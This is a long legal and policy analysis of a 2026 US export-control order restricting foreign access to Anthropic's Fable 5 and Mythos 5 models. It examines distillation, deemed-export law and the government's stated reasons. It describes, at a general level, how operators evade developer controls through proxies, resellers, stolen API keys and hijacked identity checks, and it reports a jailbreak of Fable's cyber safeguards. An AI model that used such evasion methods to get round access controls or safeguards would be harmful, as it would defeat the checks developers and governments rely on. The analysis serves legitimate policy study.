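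The basic claim that these groups used Claude and ChatGPT is credible, because a company has little to gain from inventing spies among its customers. But such reports also make the company look vigilant and its models look powerful, so how much the AI contributed is less certain. Anthropic found that the hackers in its September cases had used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and it found no malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos. The second finding suited Anthropic, because the June order had covered both of those models.

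### How companies locate users, and how users hide

The simplest control is a region block. A developer estimates a user's location from their internet address, and may also check their phone number and billing address, then refuses anyone who appears to be in a country it does not serve. A user can get around this with a proxy, a computer elsewhere that passes on the traffic. Some proxies use ordinary household connections, so the user looks like a local resident. Most of the 5,380 accounts in the network that Anthropic attributed to Moonshot appeared to be in Singapore or Japan.

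Payment records are another clue, because one card may pay for many accounts or come from a bank in a blocked country. Shared payment methods helped Anthropic link the DeepSeek accounts in February. The operators respond by using stolen cards, or virtual cards that give each account a different number.

Resellers, known in the Chinese market as "transfer stations", make both checks much less useful. They open accounts in bulk and sell access to people who can't buy it directly, so the developer sees only the reseller. Anthropic described one network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation with other customers' requests. According to the company, MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company with no visible connection to it. Another reseller's account served more than a dozen unrelated customers through American infrastructure. One customer used it to draft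 a grant application for virus research at a state-linked laboratory.

Some users steal a real account instead of creating a false one. A business that builds Claude into its software gets an API key, a string of characters that works like a password. A thief with the key can send requests in the business's name and at its expense. One French-speaking activist ran a month-long hacking campaign against European political organisations using only stolen keys. The records of Claude's developer would show only the legitimate customer's name and country.

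Anthropic can require suspicious accounts, including those that seem to operate from China, Russia or Iran, to verify their identity, and it bans those that don't. A passport check is harder to defeat than a region block, but it shows only who opened an account, not who uses it later. Genuine identities can also be sold. Anthropic found one criminal group that tricked people into completing real identity checks on other services and then took over their verified sessions.

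Developers therefore also watch how accounts behave. The American agencies advise them to look for accounts that run day and night, new subscriptions that reach their limits immediately, and groups of accounts that act together, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). The agencies also suggest that developers quietly send suspected distillers worse answers or a weaker model. This keeps the operators from learning that they have been noticed, but an honest customer under suspicion would pay for poor answers without knowing why.

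Anthropic reported in October that new defences had cut distillation of its models by 90 to 99 per cent. This figure covers only the distillation that Anthropic can detect. According to CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial*, the company acknowledged that some developers had to update their software, that the filters can block legitimate requests in fewer than 0.1 per cent of cases, and that it had not yet faced a very sophisticated and persistent attempt to get round the defences.

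### Identity checks or a licence rule

The distillers and state-linked hackers were already breaking the rules. Anthropic's terms barred access from China and Russia, and these users got in with false accounts, resellers or other people's keys. They would probably ignore a rule against foreign users too. Foreigners who give their real names and pay with their own cards would obey it, but none of these cases involved such users. Better detection and identity checks address the deception directly.

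The published cases could mislead, however, because they include only the people whom companies caught. A patient intelligence service could set up a real firm in Singapore, supply genuine documents and send a modest number of requests, and it might never look suspicious. A ban on foreign persons would exclude that firm and force the service to find a better disguise, but the service could still gain access through a similar firm incorporated in Delaware with an American director.

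Hiding one's location is also weak evidence of hostility. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with institutions in rival states and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. Many of these users may have been unable to use the model without hiding their location. An identity check can expose a false location, but a developer still has to look at what the person is doing to distinguish a civilian scientist from a spy.

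Supporters of licensing can fairly reply that companies won't build strong checks unless the law makes them. Distillers are paying customers, and Anthropic said it gave up significant revenue by blocking them. A developer that acts alone may also just push distillers to its competitors. After Anthropic tightened its defences, they reportedly turned to OpenAI, whose controls anonymous sources described as looser. A licence rule exposes every company it covers to penalties for serving the wrong person, so each has to find out who its users are. Just Security expects a similar effect from putting the Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, which would require American cloud providers and resellers to screen their customers. The June order gives the argument some support, since it apparently prompted the change in Anthropic's privacy policy.

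But Anthropic had no checks ready when the order came, so everyone lost access. A government that wants identity checks can require them directly, perhaps only for accounts above a certain volume or for the most capable models, and give companies time to build them. This rule would cover the Delaware firm as well as the Singapore one. It could also require resellers to identify their own customers, which matters more for distillation than the nationality of the person who opened the account. Even then, companies would need to share information, because the operators spread their traffic across several developers. Bloomberg reported in April that uncertainty about antitrust law was limiting this sharing, according to Just Security, and a licence requirement would not remove that obstacle.

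## Foreign persons under export law: the June 2026 order

When Lutnick required a licence for any foreign person's access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, he used export law that Congress and the Commerce Department had developed for goods, blueprints and software. Most of that law concerns things that cross a border, but the deemed-export rule applies to foreigners who are already in the United States. Chip makers, aircraft companies and universities have worked under that rule for decades.

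### The deemed-export rule

The export regulations treat some disclosures inside the United States as exports, because someone who learns there how to make something can then make it in another country. If a company releases "technology" or source code to a foreign person in the United States, the law counts this as an export to the country where that person most recently gained citizenship or permanent residency. "Technology" means the information needed to develop, make or use a product, such as drawings or process settings, but not the product itself.

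Suppose a chip company in Austin hires an engineer on a work visa to improve how it etches circuits into silicon. Before she starts, the company checks whether the Commerce Department controls the information she will need. It can share textbook physics with anyone, because the regulations exclude published information, but its own settings for gas, pressure and timing may be on the control list. The company also checks her legal status. On a work visa she is a foreign person, but if she had a green card, the rule wouldn't apply and the company could show her all of this information.

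The licence requirement also depends on the employee's citizenship. If she was born in Shanghai and later became a Canadian citizen, releasing technology to her counts as an export to Canada, and most chip technology can go there without a licence. If she is still a Chinese citizen, the company probably needs a licence. It then names her in the application, which the State, Defense and Energy departments can review.

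Until the licence arrives, she can work in the same building but may not see the settings. A release happens when she reads the settings or a colleague explains them to her. Harvard Law Review notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, explained in 2016 that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release. Having access to technology is not a release either if she never uses that access. Companies usually set out in a technology control plan who may see what.

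So the company's duty to this engineer depends on whether the technology is on a control list and on her country. Neither mattered in June, when Lutnick's requirement applied to every country and covered two models that were on no control list.

### What Lutnick ordered

Exporters normally work out for themselves whether they need a licence. With an is-informed letter, the department instead tells one company that it needs one, and the requirement takes effect without public notice or comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has used such letters fairly regularly for chips and chip-making equipment bound for China, usually naming customers who may be involved in weapons of mass destruction. A letter is often the first step towards a public rule. In August 2022 officials wrote to Nvidia about its most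 advanced chips, and in October they published general controls on similar chips.

Lutnick's letter to Anthropic named two models but did not name any customers. It required a licence before either model went "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). This covered sending a model out of the United States, moving it between or within foreign countries, and releasing it to a foreign person on American soil. Anthropic had to apply through the Commerce Department's usual online portal, and the requirement would last until BIS sent another letter, according to Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. The licence had to be "individually validated", meaning that BIS approves a particular transaction. That process is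 much better suited to a shipment of machine tools than to a service that Anthropic described as deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a wilful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. Anthropic received the letter at 5.21 on a Friday afternoon and had less than ninety minutes to comply, according to Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models*.

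He cited two legal powers, one in the Act and one in the regulations that BIS administers under it.

| | Section 4817(b)(1) of the Act | Section 744.22(b) of the regulations |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Emerging and foundational technologies essential to national security | Any item subject to the export regulations |
| What officials need first | An interagency process, with public comment, that identifies the technology | A finding of unacceptable risk that military-intelligence users will get the item |
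| Countries | The department chooses, and must include those under an embargo | A named set, including China, Russia and Venezuela |
| Form of control | Interim controls, which may include a letter to one company, or a published rule | A letter to one company, or a published rule |

Officials talked in public mainly about a jailbreak, but in the letter Lutnick relied on the risk of diversion to military intelligence. He stated that risk in the regulation's terms and gave no facts to support it.

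### Foreign nationals and foreign persons

Anthropic's phrase "any foreign national" wrongly included its employees with green cards or refugee status. A Chinese citizen with a green card could lawfully have kept working with Mythos 5 that weekend, while a British colleague on a work visa could not.

Anthropic's phrase was also too narrow, because the letter covered destinations as well as people. On the government's theory, Anthropic needed a licence to serve an American citizen who opened Fable in a Paris hotel, because the model would have "gone" to France even though she is neither a foreign national nor a foreign person. Foreign-person status can also differ within a corporate group. A German firm's subsidiary incorporated in Delaware is not a foreign person, but its parent in Munich is, and so are any German engineers the subsidiary employs on work visas.

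These distinctions would matter if a developer could apply the next order selectively. In *US government order forces commercial suspension of two frontier AI models*, Hengesbaugh advised companies to find out which of their American staff could keep using a model under such restrictions, information that few software customers have needed about the people who use their accounts.

### Whether a model is "technology"

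The June order is lawful only if the export regulations cover the models. The government's best argument starts with the weights, which are information needed to run a model. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls them the cleanest fit for export law. The department had also treated the weights of the most powerful unpublished models as technology in January 2025, when the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule added them to that category of the control list. The Trump administration declined to enforce that rule, but this doesn't defeat the June order, because section 744.22(b) can cover unlisted items.

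However, Lutnick restricted the "models" and did not mention weights. Lawyers at Mayer Brown object that information counts as technology only if it is required to develop, make or use some other item that the department regulates, and Lutnick identified no such item. They add that the word "models" appears in the regulations' definition of technology, but has been there since at least 1996 and so can't refer to AI models.

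The government could instead call a model software. That would work for a copy sent abroad, but it would weaken the case for restricting access by foreigners in the United States. The deemed-export rule covers technology and source code, which people can read, but not object code, which computers execute. A file of weights looks more like object code, since a computer can run it and nobody can learn much by reading it. Officials could reply that engineers routinely retrain and adapt weights, much as programmers modify source code. A court would have had little precedent either way.

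Rozenshtein also raises the possibility that some of a model's answers are themselves technology. If Fable wrote a working attack for a user in Moscow, it would have supplied information needed to develop a cyber weapon, and the control list includes technology for developing "intrusion software". This theory comes closest to what officials seem to have feared. It also avoids any dispute about whether the user received something, because the user plainly received the answer. But the list exempts information exchanged to disclose software flaws or respond to attacks, which covers a great deal of legitimate security work. The theory would also justify only a much smaller order, since a control on attack code would not stop a Canadian programmer from asking Fable to fix a billing page.

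### Whether remote access is an export

BIS has published three advisory opinions on cloud services, which resemble remote access to a model. In the 2009 opinion, on rented computing power, it concluded that the provider was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user", as quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The 2011 opinion covers foreign staff who run a cloud provider's systems, and the 2014 opinion covers software that customers use over the internet without downloading it. Cloud companies have relied on these opinions, and all three were still on the BIS website in June 2026, according to Mayer Brown.

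The government could reply that an advisory opinion is not a statute and that an agency may change its mind. It could add that the opinions dealt with raw computing power and ordinary programs, which do not teach a user anything in particular, whereas a frontier model can write out the steps of an attack on request. Commerce could also argue that distillation makes access equivalent to release, since a user who collects enough answers can rebuild part of the model. Anthropic's reports of distillation campaigns by DeepSeek and others would support this argument.

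Harvard Law Review finds the distillation argument weak because the regulations don't count giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export, even though a skilled programmer can, with much effort, work backwards from it to something like the source code. The comparison isn't exact, because distillation appears to work quickly and on a large scale. But distillation takes a very large number of answers, and one question reveals almost nothing about how a model works. The risk would support limits on volume or on particular accounts, not treating every conversation as an export.

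In January the U.S. House of Representatives passed a bill to address this gap, the *Remote Access Security Act*, by 369 votes to 22 (Crowell & Moring, 2026). The bill would let the Commerce Department regulate remote access as a separate activity, alongside export, re-export and transfer within a foreign country. It covers a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network if the commerce secretary finds that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The bill suggests that existing law does not already cover such use. WilmerHale notes that BIS itself had pressed for the bill.

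The government answers that Congress sometimes legislates to settle a doubt, and judges give little weight to bills that have not become law. The think tank IAPS supports the bill and, in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, describes it as clarifying the bureau's authority. It also criticises the Senate version, S. 3519, for defining cloud infrastructure services too narrowly. A law about infrastructure, meaning rented computers, might not cover a subscription to a model. In November the bill was still a proposal, and it will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless the Senate acts.

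Judging by the public arguments, the order was legally weak as applied to customers. Since 2024 the Supreme Court has required judges to decide for themselves what an ambiguous statute means, so Commerce could not win just by showing that its new reading was reasonable. Its case was much stronger for some of Anthropic's employees. An engineer who opens the weights or reads the training code has received the weights or code themselves, and Harvard Law Review accepts that access to weights is probably a release. The order was therefore most defensible for a fairly small group whose identities Anthropic already knew.

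Lutnick's letter also had a drafting problem. It required a licence to export the models, so if chatting with a model isn't an export, Anthropic could have complied and kept serving foreign customers. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser, wrote that the letter was "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all", according to Gizmodo. (An API is the connection through which other software uses a model.) Anthropic would have risked criminal liability by relying on that reading, and it had less than ninety minutes to consider it.

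The exemption for published information is a further problem for the government. If each answer from Fable releases its technology, Anthropic released that technology to the general public on 9 June, and the regulations don't cover technology that anyone can obtain. If an answer releases nothing, there was no export. Officials could reply that the exemption applies only to material that people may pass on freely, and Anthropic's terms restrict this. The case for the exemption is also much stronger for Fable than for Mythos 5, which never went on general sale.

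### From military intelligence to every foreign person

Section 744.22 concerns the military-intelligence services of certain countries. Its definition of a military-intelligence user refers to the intelligence branches of armed forces, so a civilian agency such as China's Ministry of State Security doesn't obviously qualify. Lutnick used this provision to require a licence for a Danish hospital and a Japanese schoolteacher.

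The best justification is that refusing customers in China and Russia cannot keep a remote service away from those countries' officers. Most of the accounts in the network that Anthropic attributed to Moonshot appeared to be in Singapore or Japan. The regulation requires only an unacceptable risk of diversion, and Mayer Brown's lawyers accept that the public record of the models' hacking skills gave the department a factual basis for finding that risk. A licence requirement is also milder than a prohibition, at least on paper, because officials can approve harmless cases.

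The regulation lets BIS require a licence for specific exports that carry a risk of being passed on to the armies of a few listed countries. If the mere possibility of that were enough, the list would limit nothing, and officials could require licences for exports to the whole world. Mayer Brown's lawyers call a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

The other power, Section 4817, could be broad enough because it is not limited to military intelligence or a fixed set of countries. It also expressly allows the department to impose an interim control by informing one person that a licence is required. But it applies only to technologies that the government has first identified through an interagency process with public comment. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick to ask whether he had followed that process and, if not, what allowed him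 to bypass it. They requested an answer by 26 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

Commerce could point to its 2018 request for comments on a list of possible emerging technologies, which included artificial intelligence and machine learning. That might count as public comment on AI in general, but it came years before any model like Mythos existed, and the department never completed a general control on AI from it. Kessler testified that no interagency review preceded the order, which makes this ground look even weaker. He may well be right that section 744.22 requires no such review, but section 4817 requires the interagency process to come first.

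Neither power is therefore enough on its own to support the order. Section 744.22 lets the government act quickly by private letter, but it concerns military intelligence in named countries. Section 4817 could cover everyone, but only after a process that officials seem to have skipped. The government would have had to persuade a judge that it could combine Section 744.22's speed with Section 4817's breadth.

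BIS could have used a narrower rule, section 744.6, which forbids Americans to support military-intelligence users in the same countries, including by performing a service, without a licence. It applies whether or not anything crosses a border, so it suits a chatbot much better than the deemed-export rule does. BIS can also impose it by writing to a single company. But it would have required Anthropic only to keep certain armies' intelligence services off its models, and would not have affected the Danish hospital.

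### The letters of 26 and 30 June

Lutnick's second letter, on 26 June, lifted the licence requirement only for Mythos 5, and only for the organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) put the list at more than 100 American institutions, including government agencies. Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for these trusted partners.

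For the people on that list, access now depended on their employer. An Indian engineer could use Mythos 5 at an approved American bank but not at an unlisted company. Anthropic's foreign staff could now work with Mythos 5, which had its hacking safeguards off, but they still needed a licence for Fable 5, the public version with the safeguards on, because the letter did not mention it.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, which had been offline for 18 days, after Anthropic made commitments about security and cooperation with the government. He reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that he set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. Kessler later told the House committee that companies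 now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models", according to S&P Global. After that statement, developers can see the risk of refusing a request without receiving another letter.

### Why no court ruled

Two courts have reviewed the Pentagon's designations of Anthropic, but no court has ruled on the June order, partly because the law limits challenges to export controls. Most people who challenge a federal agency's decision rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges set aside arbitrary or poorly reasoned decisions. The Export Control Reform Act exempts export-control decisions from that review. A challenger can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or acted wholly outside their powers. The second kind of claim is hard to win because an ordinary legal mistake is not enough, and in 2025 the Supreme Court compared it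 to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football.

Judges are also reluctant to second-guess officials about foreign intelligence, and much of the evidence may be secret. The companies with the best claims have reasons not to sue. A company that receives an is-informed letter needs BIS to approve its future licences, and often nobody else knows the letter exists. Anthropic, which was already suing the Pentagon, chose to negotiate with Commerce. It was preparing to sell shares to the public and was losing customers each day it was offline.

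Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, sued the US government. Its developers in Canada had lost access to Fable 5 when the order came. NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access* reports that the complaint, filed in Washington on 23 June, called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". The company asked the judge to set the order aside and said it would seek a preliminary order to stop enforcement in the meantime. Anthropic was not a party, and responded by repeating that it was "grateful to the administration".

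MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion argued the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind most American sanctions. Legion also claimed that Fable and its answers were "informational materials", which the emergency law protects from control. Lutnick hadn't invoked that law, but section 4817 contains an exception for the same materials, so the argument could still have mattered. Legion's direct challenge to the department's authority was probably more likely to succeed, because the statute still permits that kind of challenge.

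No judge ruled on any of this. Legion had dropped the case by 7 July, a week after Lutnick withdrew the controls (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*). Courts generally don't rule on an order that no longer binds anyone, so the government can avoid an unwelcome decision by ending a restriction early.

A similar case arose in the 1990s, when the American mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules on encryption software. In 1999 a panel of federal judges held that the licensing scheme violated his freedom of speech. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules, and the court sent the case back without deciding the question. Bernstein's suit had lasted about five years by then, compared with two weeks for Legion's.

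### Rules since June

The Commerce Department has not published a general rule that treats the use of an AI model as an export. Its main new rule, released on 15 November, requires licences for chips bound for data centres serving companies based in China and certain other countries. In its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security credits the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale took this as a sign that agencies had disagreed about whether to issue it.

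The rule has a firmer legal basis than the June order because a physical chip leaves the country, and BIS can attach conditions to what the buyer does with it. WilmerHale still sees the rule as an apparent expansion of BIS's authority, since it restricts a service that BIS had said was outside its control. Unlike Anthropic, the affected companies got a published text and 60 days to comment, although the rule took effect on 19 November, before that period ended.

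The rule also formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule and deleted its control on model weights, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. The control list now has no entry specifically for frontier model weights. In June the department had required a licence before a Norwegian could query Fable.

BIS could fill the gap without waiting for Congress, at least for weights. Mayer Brown's lawyers suggest using a temporary category on the control list for items the bureau has not yet classified. BIS could use that category to publish the technical features that make a model dangerous, so developers would know in advance whether their models qualified. Deciding whether a customer's question counts as an export would still require a court ruling or legislation like the Remote Access Security Act.

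## Whether the published reasons support a ban by nationality

Lutnick gave one reason in the June order, the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, and no facts to support it. Over the following days other officials gave other reasons, mostly anonymously. By 18 June the government had still published no official explanation (Duncan, *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration’s Anthropic restrictions*, Washington Post, 2026).

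The officials' statements contain five separate reasons, and each would call for a different remedy.

| Reason | Who gave it | Evidence made public | Remedy it would call for |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reported jailbreak of Fable 5 | David Sacks, on the record; several unnamed officials | None from the government; Anthropic published its own account of the Amazon report | Repair the safeguards, or withdraw the model from everyone until Anthropic has done so |
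| Diversion to foreign military intelligence | Lutnick, in a private letter that reporters obtained | None | Find and block the services concerned and the people acting for them |
| A customer with Chinese ties (SK Telecom) | Unnamed officials | Only the company's own filings | Remove the customer |
| Lost trust in Anthropic | Sacks, on the record; unnamed officials | Competing accounts of the talks | Outside testing and a duty to report problems |
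| Government systems not yet secure against the models | One unnamed official | Senator Mark Warner's second-hand account of a test | A short delay for everyone except defenders |

Only the reasons about military intelligence and SK Telecom concern foreigners. According to Duncan, officials had considered export controls because of the South Korean carrier but held off once Anthropic removed it, so the case may have lost Anthropic some goodwill but can't by itself explain the order. Semafor's report that a China-linked group had used Mythos would be a much stronger reason if any official had publicly confirmed it.

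### Amazon's warning

Fable 5 had been on sale for two days when Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told the White House that users might be able to get round its safeguards. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's AI* summarises Politico's account of what followed. Officials including Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Amodei told them the problem was limited and specific. A senior White House official later called export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

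Amazon has neither confirmed nor denied Jassy's part. A spokesperson told the Washington Examiner that governments often ask the company about security risks and that it does not share the details (*Anthropic export limits 'partly' due to suspicions over Chinese access*, 2026). Amazon has invested in Anthropic and sells access to Claude through its cloud business, so it stood to lose money from a shutdown. That makes the warning more credible, although Amazon also sells its own AI models.

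A second warning may have come from inside the government. Mint's *Trump administration clears Anthropic to roll out Claude Mythos 5*, which draws on WIRED, reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, separately raised concerns that someone could jailbreak Fable. If NSA analysts found a weakness themselves, their warning is valuable corroboration. If they were relying on Amazon's report, it adds little. Kessler, the head of export controls, told the House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". When members pressed him on whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that this work belonged to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), S&P Global reports.

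The government already knew something about Fable's safeguards before Jassy's warning. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Reuters, 2026) cites a person close to Anthropic as saying that officials had tested the model before its release and approved its deployment. If that is right, they reversed their decision within three days, and the most obvious change in that time was the Amazon report.

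Officials may not have understood the report well. One told Axios that another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*), whereas Anthropic's account concerns Fable. Mythos 5 had no hacking safeguards for its partners to bypass, so it would not be surprising if it helped them find flaws. However, the official may have been using one name for both models.

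### What Sacks and Anthropic said about the flaw

David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, gave the fullest account on the record. He wrote on X on 13 June that officials had asked Amodei to "fix the jail-break or de-deploy the model", that Amodei refused, and that the administration then acted "reluctantly". He accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety.

Anthropic's statement on the evening of the order did not mention such a request. The company said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It had reviewed a demonstration in which Fable found a few minor flaws that were already known, and it said other public models could find them without any bypass. Anthropic also argued that no developer can make a model that nobody can ever jailbreak, so if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a product, no company could release a new model.

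On 30 June Anthropic reported that in one case Fable had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models and found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 identified the same flaws. Every model it tested could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest models.

The only outside expert known to have read Amazon's report is Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security. In a public response, which the blogger thezvi quotes at length in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, she wrote that some of the flaws in the test code were already public and that the researchers had planted the others. She thought the findings should never have led to export controls. Anthropic gave her the report, presumably expecting her to be sympathetic, but she risked her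 reputation if Amazon or the government could show that she had misdescribed it. Alex Stamos, a well-known security specialist, told Reuters that Anthropic and the company that reported the problem disagreed about how serious it was.

Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that Fable did nothing dangerous in Amazon's tests. It doesn't settle whether the same method could have produced something worse on harder material, because a problem that every model can solve can't show what only the strongest model can do. A defender of the government could say that Fable did something its safeguards should have prevented, and that officials didn't have to wait for a harmful example. Anthropic replies that Amazon's researchers got only into the safety margin, where its safeguards block requests that are probably harmless.

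The blogger thezvi proposes an experiment that would help decide between these views. Testers would take real software with a flaw that Mythos can exploit but weaker models can't. They would try to exploit it using Fable and the reported method, without knowing where the flaw was, and compare the results with those from the weaker models. If Fable did no better, the bypass gave attackers nothing new. Neither Anthropic nor the government has published such a comparison.

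Sacks has a better case on Anthropic's conduct than on the flaw. Officials asked Anthropic to pause a product that was three days old, and a voluntary pause of a few days would have harmed the company much less than the order did. thezvi calls the jailbreak claim baseless but still thinks Anthropic should have taken Fable down when asked. But a refusal to pause is a reason to pause the model for everyone, not to restrict it by nationality.

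### The security experts' letter

On 14 June more than 50 security specialists, including some at Nvidia and Adobe, asked Lutnick and Cairncross to lift the restrictions, and by 23 June more than 100 had signed the request. They wrote that Anthropic's models were good at finding and exploiting flaws, but not uniquely so, and that it was dangerous to take the best tools from defenders while rival states were catching up. Reuters' *Cyber leaders urge US to lift curbs on Anthropic’s security models* (2026) reports that they named the Chinese model Kimi among those with similar abilities.

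These two points are in some tension, because defenders lose little when Mythos disappears if other models are nearly as good. Joshua Saxe, one of the signatories, told Reuters that Mythos was almost certainly the best model for finding bugs, but only an incremental advance on already open models. On his view, the defenders' loss was modest, as was any benefit a foreign intelligence service would have got from the model.

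Anthropic's descriptions of Mythos help the government's case. When it launched Mythos 5, Anthropic claimed "the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world", and on 30 June it wrote that only the most skilled human experts were better at finding and exploiting flaws. An official who believed this had good reason to keep the unrestricted model away from hostile states. But the trouble in June began with Fable, whose safeguards were meant to remove that cybersecurity advantage.

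### Senator Warner and the NSA test

On 11 June, the day before the order, Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a hearing that Mythos had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He said General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and the military's Cyber Command, had told him this. The Economist quoted the remark, and many social media users then took it to mean that Mythos had hacked the NSA.

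The incident was an authorised test on the government's own networks. An unnamed official told the Associated Press that Anthropic and the intelligence agencies had run it together under Project Glasswing (Finley, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*). The official said that Mythos had identified certain flaws within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment. Shashank Joshi, who wrote the Economist article, later said that it would be a mistake to read the quotation literally and that he should have added caveats. He thought the result surely depended on using Mythos with other tools under very particular conditions, according to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*.

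Finding a flaw is a much smaller achievement than breaking in, and the official's version is more cautious and more specific than Warner's. Warner may have repeated Rudd's words accurately, and Rudd may have been speaking loosely. Mythos probably did find real weaknesses in important systems quickly when authorized testers used it to look for them. Nobody has published how much access the testers started with, which matters a lot because classified networks are normally cut off from the public internet.

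This test probably explains why an official told Axios that the models had to stay locked down until the government's national security systems were hardened, perhaps within a few weeks. That is a sensible reason for a delay, and the length of the shutdown fits the estimate. But the NSA probably ran the test on Mythos Preview. Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported in April that the agency was already using that version, and Mythos 5 came out only two days before Warner spoke. The June order did not cover Mythos Preview, and allied users kept it, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours*. If officials were worried about what the NSA had seen, the order still let foreign users keep the model that had probably shown it.

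Warner drew a different lesson from the test, arguing that the government should require developers to submit their models for testing before release, whoever the customers are.

### The House members' questions

CyberScoop's *Lawmakers leery about Trump administration's Anthropic order* (2026) reported that members of Congress were wary of the order. The four House members who wrote to Lutnick on 18 June asked twelve questions, several of them about the evidence. They asked what facts supported the finding of a risk of military-intelligence use, which technical evaluations supported it and who had carried them out. They also asked whether other public models had the same capability, and whether officials had given Anthropic their evidence and a chance to fix the problem first. In the letter, which Rep. Liccardo's office published, they offered to hear the answers in a classified meeting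 if necessary.

Lutnick does not appear to have answered in public by their deadline of 26 June or since. Kessler partly answered two of the questions when he testified that no interagency review had taken place and that CAISI was responsible for technical assessment. Sacks and the unnamed officials had by then given their version of the talks with Anthropic. Nobody has answered the question about military intelligence, the most important one for a ban on foreigners.

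### Why officials used a rule about foreigners

A jailbreak works equally well for an American and a foreigner. If Anthropic had been able to check every user's nationality on 12 June, it would have cut off only foreign persons. Any American criminal with a subscription could have kept using Fable with the reported flaw, as could a foreign spy with a false American identity. According to IBTimes UK, Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI cyber official, said hackers already buy American identities to reach restricted models.

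The government can answer that it had no better tool. No statute lets officials recall an AI model, the executive order of 2 June was voluntary, and Anthropic had refused to act. Export law was available and worked immediately, but it covers only exports and foreign persons, so any order under it has to be written as a restriction on foreigners. The evidence supports this account. Officials said they had first asked for a voluntary withdrawal, and they confirmed to the Wall Street Journal that the order was meant to make Anthropic take the model down completely, according to thezvi.

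This account explains the form of the order better than any of the published worries about foreigners, but it does not justify a ban by nationality. If it is right, officials wanted nobody to have Fable and used nationality only as the legal means. The plan also worked only because Anthropic could not tell its users apart by nationality.

It also doesn't explain why Lutnick included Mythos 5, whose users were approved partners with no need to bypass anything. thezvi argues that Lutnick could have restricted Fable alone and let those partners and Anthropic's own staff carry on. A worry about military intelligence would explain the wider order, since Mythos 5 would be more useful to a hostile state. But Anthropic could have addressed that worry by suspending its foreign partners, a short list of known organisations.

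Officials could also argue that foreigners deserve stricter treatment even when the flaw is the same for everyone, because the FBI can arrest a hacker in Ohio but not a Russian intelligence officer in Moscow. This argument is reasonable, but it concerns where people are and whom they work for. It gives no reason to shut out a British engineer in San Francisco, who can be arrested as easily as her American colleagues. Anthropic already refused customers in China and Russia, so most of the people the order newly excluded lived in countries the company was willing to serve.

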